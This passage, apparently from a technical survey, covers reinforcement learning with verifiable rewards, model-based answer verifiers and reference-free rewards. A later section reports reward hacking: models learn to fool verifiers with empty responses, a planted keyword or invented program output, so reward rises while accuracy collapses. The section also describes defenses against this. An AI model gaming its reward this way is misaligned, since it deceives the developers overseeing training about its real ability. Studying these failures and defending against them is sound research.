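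None of these studies tests transfer to open-ended work. A program can grade all the tasks that Huan and colleagues describe as needing little reasoning, which include answering questions about a passage and following instructions with checkable constraints.

### From mathematics to conversation

Yin and colleagues tested open-ended work directly. Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change both the training prompts and the way responses are scored. Yin and colleagues varied these separately and kept the rest of the training nearly identical. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used PPO on 5,000 prompts, repeated 15 times, which took about three hours on eight processors.

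The prompts came from three collections. The first contained competition mathematics, the second contained questions with known answers from many subjects, mostly scientific, and the third contained chat requests with no reference answer, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A rule-based verifier checked the mathematics answers, and a small model compared answers to the multi-subject questions with the reference answers. A reward model with 8 billion parameters could score responses to any of the prompts.

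For open-ended quality, Yin and colleagues used two benchmarks in which a judge model compares two responses to the same request. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 requests and measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's response to one from GPT-4 Turbo, with an adjustment for length. Arena-Hard has 500 requests and uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. The main results were:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
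|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics prompts, rule verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Supporters of the companies' bet can cite the second row. That model was trained only on mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers, yet its conversation scores rose sharply. Its gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training when measured on AlpacaEval, and 71% as large on Arena-Hard.

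The third row is harder for them to explain. The chat-trained model saw no reference answers, and only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet it achieved 93% of the other model's gain on MATH-500 and was far better at conversation. HumanEval programming scores rose about equally in both runs, from 58.5% to between 82% and 83%. Training with the verifier had a clearer advantage on the AIME, where it raised the score from 7.7% to 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for chat training. A developer who wanted one small general-purpose model and could do only one of these runs would do better to train it on chat.

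Both the prompts and the reward affected AlpacaEval scores:

| Training prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | not applicable | 54.0% |
| Chat | not applicable | 61.2% |

Replacing the verifier with the reward model made little difference on mathematics problems, where responses differ mostly in whether the answer is right. It made more difference on questions from many subjects, where explanations can also vary in quality. Covering more subjects with a verifier helped only slightly. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained from the same base model with 46 times as many prompts of this kind, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, so a lack of checkable problems doesn't seem to explain the verifier runs' weaker results.

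Adding more chat prompts, by contrast, kept raising the AlpacaEval score. The model reached 34.8% with 1,000 prompts, more than it had with 5,000 mathematics problems, and 46.4% with 3,000. Larger sets also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the gain. MATH-500 changed much less, from 76.4% with 1,000 chat prompts to 79.2% with 5,000. The large gain in mathematics from so few prompts, on mostly unrelated subjects, suggests that the training mainly brought out an ability the base model already had. Another possible reason, according to Yin and colleagues, is that a good reward model may recognize correct reasoning.

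Developers can use both rewards, but the order matters. Training with the mathematics verifier first and the chat reward model second gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard, both above the scores in the main comparison, but only 48.8% on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Training on checkable tasks can therefore also make a model's open-ended answers worse.

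### Learning to give a usable answer

A base model has learned to continue text, so it may ramble, repeat itself or fail to stop. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. A judge will nearly always prefer a finished answer to one that never concludes, so a model could gain many points by finishing its answers, without giving better advice.

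The timing of the gains supports this explanation. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model scored 3.0% on AlpacaEval and 7.3% on HumanEval, well below the base model's programming score. After five passes, it scored 27.2% and 81.1%. A model can't learn that much programming from four more passes through mathematics problems. It had presumably learned to present its answers in a form the tests could use, and Yin and colleagues explain the uneven scores after one pass the same way. Ten further passes added less than three points on AlpacaEval, while the chat-trained model improved from 42.4% to 61.2%.

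The best test is to start from a model that already knows how to answer requests. Yin and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 20.8% | 26.0% |
| Mathematics prompts, rule verifier | 46.8% | 23.3% | 27.2% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 47.8% | 29.9% | 31.4% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 47.2% | 35.1% | 45.9% |

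Here, training with the verifier added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, while chat training still produced large gains. This would be expected if most of the verifier's benefit to the Qwen base model had come from teaching it to answer properly. The result isn't conclusive, because the Llama model also gained little in mathematics and so had less to transfer. Repeating the test with an instruction-trained model that improves a lot at mathematics would distinguish between the two explanations.

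One result is weak evidence against the simplest version of this account. Yin and colleagues also trained the Qwen base model to imitate 5,000 conversations, which should have shown it what a normal answer looks like. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 2.6% and its Arena-Hard score to 12.6%. Its MATH-500 score also fell, from 71.6% to 46.2%, so this training seems to have harmed the model in general, which makes it a poor guide to the effect of learning the right form alone.

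The same question applies to the mathematics gains. Yin and colleagues argue that these reflect better reasoning, because format errors accounted for only 1.8% of the base model's answers on MATH-500, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6% after training with the verifier. However, their count of reasoning errors includes responses that repeated the same few characters over and over or merely restated the problem, so some of the improvement could still come from producing a proper answer. Formatting alone had a large effect on the score of an 8-billion-parameter base model that they tested on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Many of its programs contained written-out codes for line breaks instead of actual line breaks, and correcting this raised its score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. Yin and colleagues made the same correction for every model, so it doesn't distort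 their comparison, but few researchers examine the answers their graders reject this closely.

### What the judges reward

Judge models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers, and training with a reward model can make a model write them. After chat training, the median AlpacaEval response was 729 tokens, compared with 668 for the base model and 434 to 440 for the models trained with a verifier. Length explains some of the chat-trained model's success, since adjusting for it lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 68.8% to 61.2%. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and formatting lowered its score from 79.4% to 77.0% and the mathematics-trained model's from 64.2% to 62.8%, so the gap between them hardly changed. The models trained with a verifier can't have gained by writing more, since their answers were shorter than the base model's.

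The first judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Yin and colleagues then had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the models again:

| Training | AlpacaEval, Qwen2 | AlpacaEval, Gemini | Arena-Hard, Qwen2 | Arena-Hard, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | 29.9% | 8.9% | 64.2% | 32.8% |
| Many subjects, verifier | 35.1% | 11.4% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| Chat, reward model | 61.2% | 21.9% | 79.4% | 40.5% |

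Gemini gave much lower scores, but it also ranked the chat-trained model first, by margins well beyond the likely sampling error. On AlpacaEval, that model won more than twice as often as the mathematics-trained one under either judge. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, because the chat-trained model usually beat GPT-4 Turbo by Qwen2's figures but lost nearly four times out of five by Gemini's.

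Yin and colleagues didn't have Gemini, the second judge, evaluate the base model, so its results confirm that chat training beat verifier training, but not that verifier training improved conversation. Such a large improvement is unlikely to disappear under another judge, especially since the base model often failed to finish its answers, but its size could change a lot.

Both judges and the reward model are language models, so they may share biases that people don't have, which would favor the model trained on a reward model's scores. Training with two smaller reward models gave AlpacaEval scores of about 54% and Arena-Hard scores slightly above 80%, so the result doesn't depend on one reward model. But all three reward models came from the same family and were trained on the same preference data. Ratings from people who didn't know which model had written each answer would be better evidence.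 They would also show whether advice that a judge rates highly is correct and useful, which neither benchmark measures well.

### Replications and larger models

The same pattern appeared when Yin and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base. Mathematics training raised its AlpacaEval score from 14.2% to 35.6%, and chat training raised it to 63.6%. The two trained models scored similarly on MATH-500 (82.4% and 81.0%), and the chat-trained one scored higher on the AIME (15.7% versus 13.5%). Most of these results come from single runs. When the team repeated one of the 4-billion-parameter runs, scores changed by at most 2.1 points, except on a small science test, where the change was 4 points. Variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain differences of 20 or 30 points on AlpacaEval, but it could explain the small differences in mathematics.

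*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) partly replicates the finding that chat training helps with mathematics. Its model went through several stages of reinforcement learning, the first based on human preferences. The prompts in that stage included no mathematics or programming, yet scores in both improved. The model had already been trained to imitate good answers, so the gain is harder to explain as a base model learning to respond. The preference training also made the model less repetitive and wordy, which may account for some of the benefit. No matching stage tested whether training on checkable tasks improved conversation.

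Yin and colleagues trained models to answer without a long passage of working, so their experiment could also have missed some of the benefit of reasoning. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to think before answering chat requests, with a reward model scoring the result. On average, these models scored 1.5 to 4 points higher than similar models that answered directly, and they were usually better at creative writing. So habits of reasoning can improve open-ended work. But these models had practiced on open-ended requests, so their results don't show that habits learned from mathematics alone would carry over.

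Leading systems differ from these small models in ways that could change the result in either direction. Yin and colleagues graded about 61,000 responses in each main run, compared with more than five million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and limited each response to 3,072 tokens. Larger-scale training could build habits, such as recovering from a failed approach, that short answers to competition problems never require. Yin and colleagues did not test tasks that take many steps, where such habits should matter most. But companies start this training with models that already answer requests well. If the conversation gains in these experiments came mostly from learning to do that, leading systems have little left to gain from it.

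## Models that check free-form answers

Researchers who train a model on questions from many subjects often need a second model, called a verifier, to check its answers. A chemistry or finance question may have a single right answer that people can write in dozens of ways, and a simple program recognizes only some of them. Model-based verifiers are one response to Toner's question of where, beyond mathematics and programming, developers can grade answers automatically. They allow training on more subjects, but they make mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit.

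### Why matching rules reject correct answers

Rule-based verifiers, such as the answer matching that DeepSeek used for mathematics, work well for whole numbers but badly for many other kinds of answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, describe a physics question about the work needed to push a box. The reference answer was "4.9 J", and the rules rejected the model's answer of "4.9 N·m", even though a joule is a newton-meter. In a chemistry question with the reference answer "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", the rules rejected a full sentence that gave both pressures and named the liquid each belonged to.

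A programmer could add a rule for joules, but every subject has its own units, notation and phrases. Mathematical answers are also hard to check when they are longer than a single number. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used checker rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni, partly because the letter i was formatted differently in the two answers. It also rejected a correct formula that used m for a counting variable where the reference used n.

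Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three popular rule-based verifiers, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. In mathematics, more than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set of problems. On general science questions, one of the three verifiers accepted only 47% of correct answers. Stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match, so the rules missed more of their correct answers and can become less accurate as training improves a model.

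Developers can avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions, as DeepSeek did for science, but the options help models in a way that real work doesn't. When Aggarwal and colleagues tested models on mathematics and engineering questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them. If each question had ten options and o3 guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, guessing would explain about four points of the 12-point difference. The rest probably comes from o3 working backward from the options, as Aggarwal and colleagues saw another model do.

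### A question, a reference answer and a response

A model-based verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the answer from the response, then returns a verdict. Ma and colleagues give an example in which the question asks for the solution of the equation

x(dy/dx) + y = x²y²

In one example, the reference answer is 1/y = −x² + Cx, and the model's answer is y = 1/(Cx − x²). The verifier reorders the terms in the reference, takes the reciprocal of both sides, finds that the two answers match, and returns "Yes". Software converts the "Yes" into a reward.

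The verifier is instructed not to solve the question again. Comparing two formulas is much easier than solving a differential equation, so a small model can often check answers that it could not have produced.

### Building General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues wanted training questions from many subjects, with answers short enough to compare. They collected them in four steps:

1. They started with about 5 million items from educational websites and forums, returned to the original pages, and kept questions that had a clear answer written by a person.
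2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro selected questions with short answers that a verifier could check, which left about 1 million.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each question by subject, difficulty and type of answer. Mathematics dominated the collection, so the team removed mathematics problems below university level.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried each question eight times. The team removed questions that it always got right, which were too easy, and those that it always got wrong, which were often faulty.

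About 230,000 questions remained. The last step also removed some good but difficult questions. If Gemini could solve a question 10% of the time, it would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The collection therefore consists mostly of questions that an existing model could answer fairly often.

Gemini could also have checked the answers during training, but using it for every response would have cost too much. Ma and colleagues instead trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, starting from a small Qwen mathematics model. They trained it on Gemini's attempted answers and Gemini's judgments of whether those answers matched the references. The verifier learned to write a short comparison before its verdict. Even this small model used a noticeable amount of computing power, and in some runs it occupied two of the eight processors in each machine.

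The reward had two parts. A response with no recognizable final answer received −0.5. An answer that the verifier accepted received

1 − 0.05 × min(10, |length of reference − length of answer|)

An accepted answer scored 0.8 if its length differed from the reference's by four units, and 0.5 if it differed by ten or more. Ma and colleagues included this penalty to discourage long answers.

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even a small length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose the verifier accepts all eight answers to a question, but one is slightly too long and earns 0.95 while the other seven earn 1. The long answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, the same as if the long answer had been wrong. On easy questions, the reward can push a model toward the reference answer's length as strongly as it pushes toward correctness on other questions.

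### Gains across subjects

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter version's scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, appear below beside those of its base model and of Alibaba's own instruction-trained version:

| Subject | Base model | Alibaba's version | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58.9% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
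| Chemistry | 45.1% | 57.3% | 62.1% |
| Engineering | 34.5% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Physics | 50.0% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Health | 46.6% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Law | 25.5% | 31.3% | 32.1% |
| Philosophy | 34.9% | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| History | 39.1% | 48.3% | 47.0% |
| All subjects | 47.7% | 57.0% | 58.9% |

General-Reasoner beat its base model in every subject. But base models often improve simply by learning to give a usable answer, so Alibaba's version is a fairer comparison. General-Reasoner scored four or five points higher than that version in mathematics, chemistry and engineering, less than one point higher in law, and no higher in philosophy or history. The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the extra gains went mainly to subjects with a lot of calculation, even though the training questions covered many others.

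Training the same base model on only the mathematics questions gave a more controlled comparison. This model scored 56.9% on MMLU-Pro, achieving 82% of the gain from training on the full collection. The other subjects mattered more on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, where the base model scored 26.7%, the mathematics-trained model 29.8% and the model trained on everything 34.2%. Broader training questions therefore helped, at least on tests that a program can grade, though Yin and colleagues found little benefit in open-ended conversation.

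The team also tested the verifier by training two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps, one with the new verifier and one with rules. The copy trained with the new verifier scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 58.1% for the other, and led by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the other tests. These differences are small considering that, among 50,000 answers Gemini considered correct, the rules accepted 22.2% and the new verifier 78.7%.

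Those acceptance rates come from a sample in which Gemini had approved every answer. The comparison therefore favored the new verifier, which Gemini had also taught. The rates also don't measure how often either verifier accepted a wrong answer.

### Answers that are whole expressions

Aggarwal and colleagues applied the method to harder answers in their Principia project. They built a collection of about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. Most of these answers have many equivalent forms.

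To compare verifiers, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which o3 and the rule-based checker math-verify disagreed. Math-verify had accepted half of them, and o3 had accepted the other half. Two people judged each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed. On those answers, o3 was right 94% of the time and math-verify 6%. The sample leaves out the many answers that both checkers judged correctly, so the 6% doesn't mean that math-verify is usually wrong.

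The test covered 13 model-based verifiers in all, and Aggarwal and colleagues list results for nine. General-purpose models did better than most models trained specifically for checking. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human judgments in 95.2% of cases, and even Qwen3-4B reached 92.3%, while General-Reasoner's verifier reached 82.7%.

A checker's types of error are more informative than its total number of errors. General-Reasoner's verifier and GPT-OSS-120B both accepted more than 90% of the correct answers, but their published precision and recall imply that General-Reasoner's verifier accepted 14 wrong answers and GPT-OSS-120B only two. The same measures imply that math-verify, which uses rules, accepted 88 wrong answers, so rules that almost never accept a wrong number can still accept wrong answers that are complicated expressions.

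Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three of these verifiers on two sets of problems. DeepScaleR contains competition mathematics, mostly with numerical answers. The scores are averages over tests with expressions, numbers and multiple-choice options as answers:

| Verifier used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.31% | 13.31% |
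| Math-verify | 28.67% | 16.30% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 29.93% | 9.54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45% | 31.80% |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers but mattered a great deal for complicated ones. Training on Principia with General-Reasoner's verifier made the model worse than before, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can seriously damage training.

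Skill learned on problems with easier answers also carried over to problems with complicated ones. On the project's own test, which requires expressions as answers, the base model scored 11.3%. Training on DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly numerical, raised this to 27.4% with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, and training on Principia raised it to 29.7%. DeepScaleR therefore produced almost nine-tenths as large a gain as Principia. For this model, training on complicated answers required a better verifier but improved the score only a little more than training on easier answers did.

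### Calculation and context

A language model may fail to recognize that two long formulas have the same value, because it calculates unreliably. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) found that miscalculation was the largest cause of errors in existing verifiers. Their 4-billion-parameter verifier can call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. When it needs a calculation, it writes a short program and uses the output to reach its verdict.

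Feng and colleagues first trained the verifier to imitate about 29,000 successful uses of these tools. They then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, with a bonus of 0.5 if the verifier had used a tool, and there was a penalty of 0.5 for a wrong verdict reached without a tool. This second stage was a form of RLVR, since a program can compare a verdict with a label. It raised accuracy from 76% to 90% on the cases where the verifier used tools. On three tests of answer checking, CoSineVerifier scored 96.6%, 91.9% and 89.7%, compared with 96.1%, 88.7% and 87.5% for the much larger o3.

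Feng and colleagues also report that models trained with its verdicts did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME than models trained with other verifiers. AIME answers are whole numbers, so these results don't show how much the tools would help a model learn science.

Accurate calculation can't settle every case, because whether two answers are equivalent may depend on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. The answer 1 + 3.14 is wrong if the question asks for an exact value, but acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π.

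A fixed tolerance doesn't solve this, because one wide enough to cover the roughly 0.04% difference between the two values would also accept 10,003 as the answer to a counting problem whose answer is 10,000. Whether an answer needs a unit also depends on the question. "6.79" is complete if the question asks for a torque in newton-meters, but ambiguous if the question doesn't specify the unit.

AutoVerifier's rules for such conventions are derived from its own errors. Its developers ran it on 5,000 labeled examples and grouped the recurring errors. For each group, a language model wrote a "rule card" stating when a rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to make no decision. If code could make the comparison reliably, the card became a small program, which the developers kept only if it made no new errors on the 5,000 examples. Cards that required judgment became instructions for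 GPT-5.4-Mini, which handled every case the programs did not decide.

The finished system averaged 93.05% on four tests, compared with 91.29% for GPT-5.4-Mini using the same instructions without the programs. The programs decided about a third of the cases, and people can read and edit them, unlike a neural network. Zhao, Shi and Shi examined 80 of the remaining disagreements with the tests' labels and attributed 53 to faulty labels or ambiguous questions and 27 to the verifier. Verifiers that score above 90% may therefore be approaching the point where people disagree about what counts as the same answer. But the *AutoVerifier* results come from fixed sets of answers, and a verifier can do well on those and still fail in training.

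### What fixed error rates do to the reward

Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers at a rate t and wrong answers at a rate f. If the model's true accuracy is p, its expected reward is

E[r] = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8p. Raising accuracy from 20% to 30% increases the expected reward from 0.26 to 0.34, a gain of 0.08 instead of the 0.10 that an error-free checker would give. The constant 0.1 has no effect on learning, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The checker's errors therefore multiply the difference in expected reward between correct and wrong answers by t − f, here 0.8.

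Wen and colleagues' argument about sound and unsound reasoning has the same form, with α and β in place of t and f. Correct answers still become more likely, but more slowly.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of GRPO. Accuracy rises toward 100% if t is greater than f, drifts if they are equal, and falls toward zero if t is smaller.

Experiments partly support the theory. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 on average. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when it trained without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the theory predicts it would learn.

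The formula also helps explain why rules did so little harm in the General-Reasoner experiment. They accepted few correct answers, but they probably accepted even fewer wrong ones, so t − f was small but positive. However, the copy trained with rules stopped improving after about 60 steps, while the other kept improving. Rules reject nearly all correct answers of some types, such as lists and phrases, and a model can't learn from questions that never earn it a reward.

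Averages can also hide how often a verifier rewards wrong answers on hard questions. If a model answers correctly 1% of the time, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts correct answers in 0.9% of all responses and wrong answers in 9.9%, so only one reward in 12 goes to a correct answer. Rewarding wrong answers does little lasting harm if they have nothing in common, because training doesn't keep reinforcing the same mistake, but it is much more dangerous if they share a feature that the model can reproduce.

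### When the model learns which wrong answers pass

The formula treats f as a fixed number, but f depends on which wrong answers the model gives, and training changes those. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects every wrong one, except that it always accepts responses with a certain meaningless feature. The model answers 20% of questions correctly when it makes a real attempt, and always fails when it uses the feature. At first, 1% of its responses have the feature:

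| Responses with the feature | True accuracy | Average reward | f | t − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| 99% | 0.2% | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.09 |

At the start, this verifier looks better than the one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, but training favors the feature because a response with it earns 1, while a real attempt earns 0.18 on average. The reward rises toward its maximum as accuracy falls toward zero, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

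Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this failure on purpose. They trained small open models to add and subtract long decimals, which a program can check perfectly, then added errors to the checker. In one run, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python". The model learned to write what looked like a program and invent its output. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a perfect checker.

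When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model usually put it before mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy reached 64.3% and then stopped rising because nearly every response already earned the full reward. The damage therefore depended on whether the rewarded behavior interfered with solving the problem and on how often the model already behaved that way.

Egashira and colleagues made one checker accept answers close to the correct value on either side, and another accept close answers on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at first but led to worse results, because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

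Rejecting correct answers did much less damage than accepting wrong ones. One checker rejected everything written in English, which at first included nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. These experiments cover one simple task with artificial errors, but they explain why accepting wrong answers is usually the more serious fault in a verifier.

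The same thing happens without planted errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had begun to give very short responses with no solution, and a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting them. When the team tried similar empty responses on a dozen verifiers, most accepted some of them. General-Reasoner's verifier accepted one kind on 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics test. Larger judges were often more vulnerable, and having a judge reason first or vote several times did not reliably help.

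Huang and colleagues found that training a verifier to be more accurate could also make it easier to fool. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers and tested it on answers that rule-based checks had rejected. Training raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But when they used this verifier to train another model by reinforcement learning, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of that model fell. The model had learned to get the reward by submitting single symbols or meaningless text.

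Exploitation is a plausible explanation for the Principia result too. On the 168 disputed cases, General-Reasoner's verifier had a t of about 0.93 and an f of about 0.15. If these rates had stayed fixed during training, the gap between them should have slowed learning only slightly, but the model ended up worse than when it started. The disputed cases came from other models' answers, so the verifier may have made different errors during training.

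Wrongly accepted answers do not always become more common during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming problems with weak unit tests, which accepted about 15% of the programs that stronger tests rejected. Across three model families, the share of such programs did not rise. One likely reason is that exploiting a gap in one problem's tests seldom helps with another problem, whereas a judge may wrongly accept the same empty response to thousands of questions.

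### Making verifiers harder to fool

The simplest defense is to train the verifier to reject empty answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 responses, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting verifiers accepted almost none of the empty responses in the tests, which had not appeared in the added examples. The smaller verifier also agreed with people's judgments as well as before, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, according to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested this defense during reinforcement learning.

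Gupta and Joshi describe a similar method that researchers did test in training, which retrains a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two sets of problems. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

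Whether the verifier writes out its reasoning also matters. Huang and colleagues tested one that outputs only a verdict. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the trained model's AIME score rose steadily to 21.7%. They suggest this kind of verifier is harder to mislead because it writes no intermediate text that a response could influence.

Many developers use a hybrid, in which a model checks only the answers that rules have rejected. Huang and colleagues used an ordinary small model this way and raised average scores on mathematics tests by 2.3 points over rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. On general science, where rules missed more correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. A hybrid saves computation and recovers correct answers. It doesn't prevent exploitation, because every meaningless answer still goes to the model after the rules reject it, and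 the verifier that failed after 450 steps was part of a hybrid.

Developers can also use a more reliable checker on some training steps. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten. This rescued runs that would otherwise have stopped improving, but runs that would have collapsed needed it on every second step. Outside arithmetic, a nearly perfect check may require an expert or a very expensive model, so using it that often could be impractical. A cheaper precaution is to have a stronger model grade a sample of responses during training, as Huang and colleagues did. If the stronger model's scores fall while the reward rises, the developer can stop the run.

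The evidence for these defenses is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### The need for a reference answer

All these verifiers accept answers in more forms, but they still need a reference answer for comparison. Ma and colleagues took their reference answers from solutions people had posted online, and kept only questions with short answers. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the Principia problems, which had no existing answers. The same model then attempted each problem eight times and judged which attempts were equivalent. If at least five matched, their shared answer became the reference.

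This procedure needs no human answer key, but it favors problems that an existing model answers consistently, and a mistake the model makes repeatedly becomes the reference answer. When comparing attempts, GPT-OSS-120B sometimes labeled A equal to B and B equal to C but A not equal to C, so Aggarwal and colleagues had to add a step to resolve these contradictions.

A reference answer is much less useful when good answers can differ in substance. Two lawyers might recommend different strategies for the same case, and both could be sound. A verifier that compared one lawyer's advice with the other's would measure agreement, so it could reject the better advice. More accurate matching would not fix this, so developers need another kind of reward, such as a rubric, to train models on such work.

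## Rewards for tasks with no reference answer to match

For work such as legal advice, where good answers can differ in substance, researchers have looked for rewards that need less ground truth. Some methods still use a reference answer but don't compare the model's answer with it. Rubrics replace the reference answer with a list of criteria, and in self-grading the model grades its own answers. The less ground truth a method uses, the more its reward depends on a language model's grading.

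### Rewarding working that leads to the answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The model writes its reasoning, and software stops it before it answers. The software then inserts the reference answer and uses the probability the model assigns to it, given that reasoning, as the reward.

The method follows from ordinary RLVR. Let x be the question, z the working, y the model's answer and y* the reference answer. If the verifier demands an exact match, the average reward for one piece of working, over all the answers the model might sample after it, is

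Σ P(y | x, z) × 1[y = y*] = P(y* | x, z)

The sum runs over every possible answer y, and 1[y = y*] equals 1 when y is the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Only the term for the reference answer remains, so the average reward is the probability of that answer. RLVR estimates that probability by sampling an answer and checking it, while VeriFree calculates it directly.

If a chain of reasoning leads to the reference answer 10% of the time, RLVR gives it a reward of 1 in one attempt out of ten on average and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives it 0.1 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that removing this randomness never makes the training updates noisier. VeriFree's reward can also separate better reasoning from worse when every sampled answer would have been wrong, whereas GRPO with a verifier provides no training signal in that case.

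VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, but weights this training by the reward. Earlier methods of this kind gave it the same weight whatever reasoning came before the answer. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the reasoning ends with seven apples, but the correct answer is six. Training the model to write "6" there would teach it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree mostly avoids this because "6" is improbable after such reasoning, so the reward and the training weight are small.

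On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a model-based verifier. The gains were uneven across subjects, as they were for General-Reasoner. The mathematics score rose from 38.9% to 64.1%, and the law score from 17.3% to 20.0%. VeriFree therefore removes the need to run a verifier, but these results don't show that it works on tasks where a verifier wouldn't.

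### More than one correct wording

The derivation assumes that only one string of text is correct. Suppose the reference answer is "8/5". After one chain of reasoning, the model writes "8/5" 50% of the time and "1.6" another 45% of the time, so it is right 95% of the time. After a second chain, it writes "8/5" 60% of the time and is otherwise wrong. VeriFree gives the first chain a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.6, although the first leads to a right answer more often. Zhou and colleagues found that a single reference wording was still enough to improve reasoning in practice, but the problem should grow with longer answers, which people can phrase in more ways.

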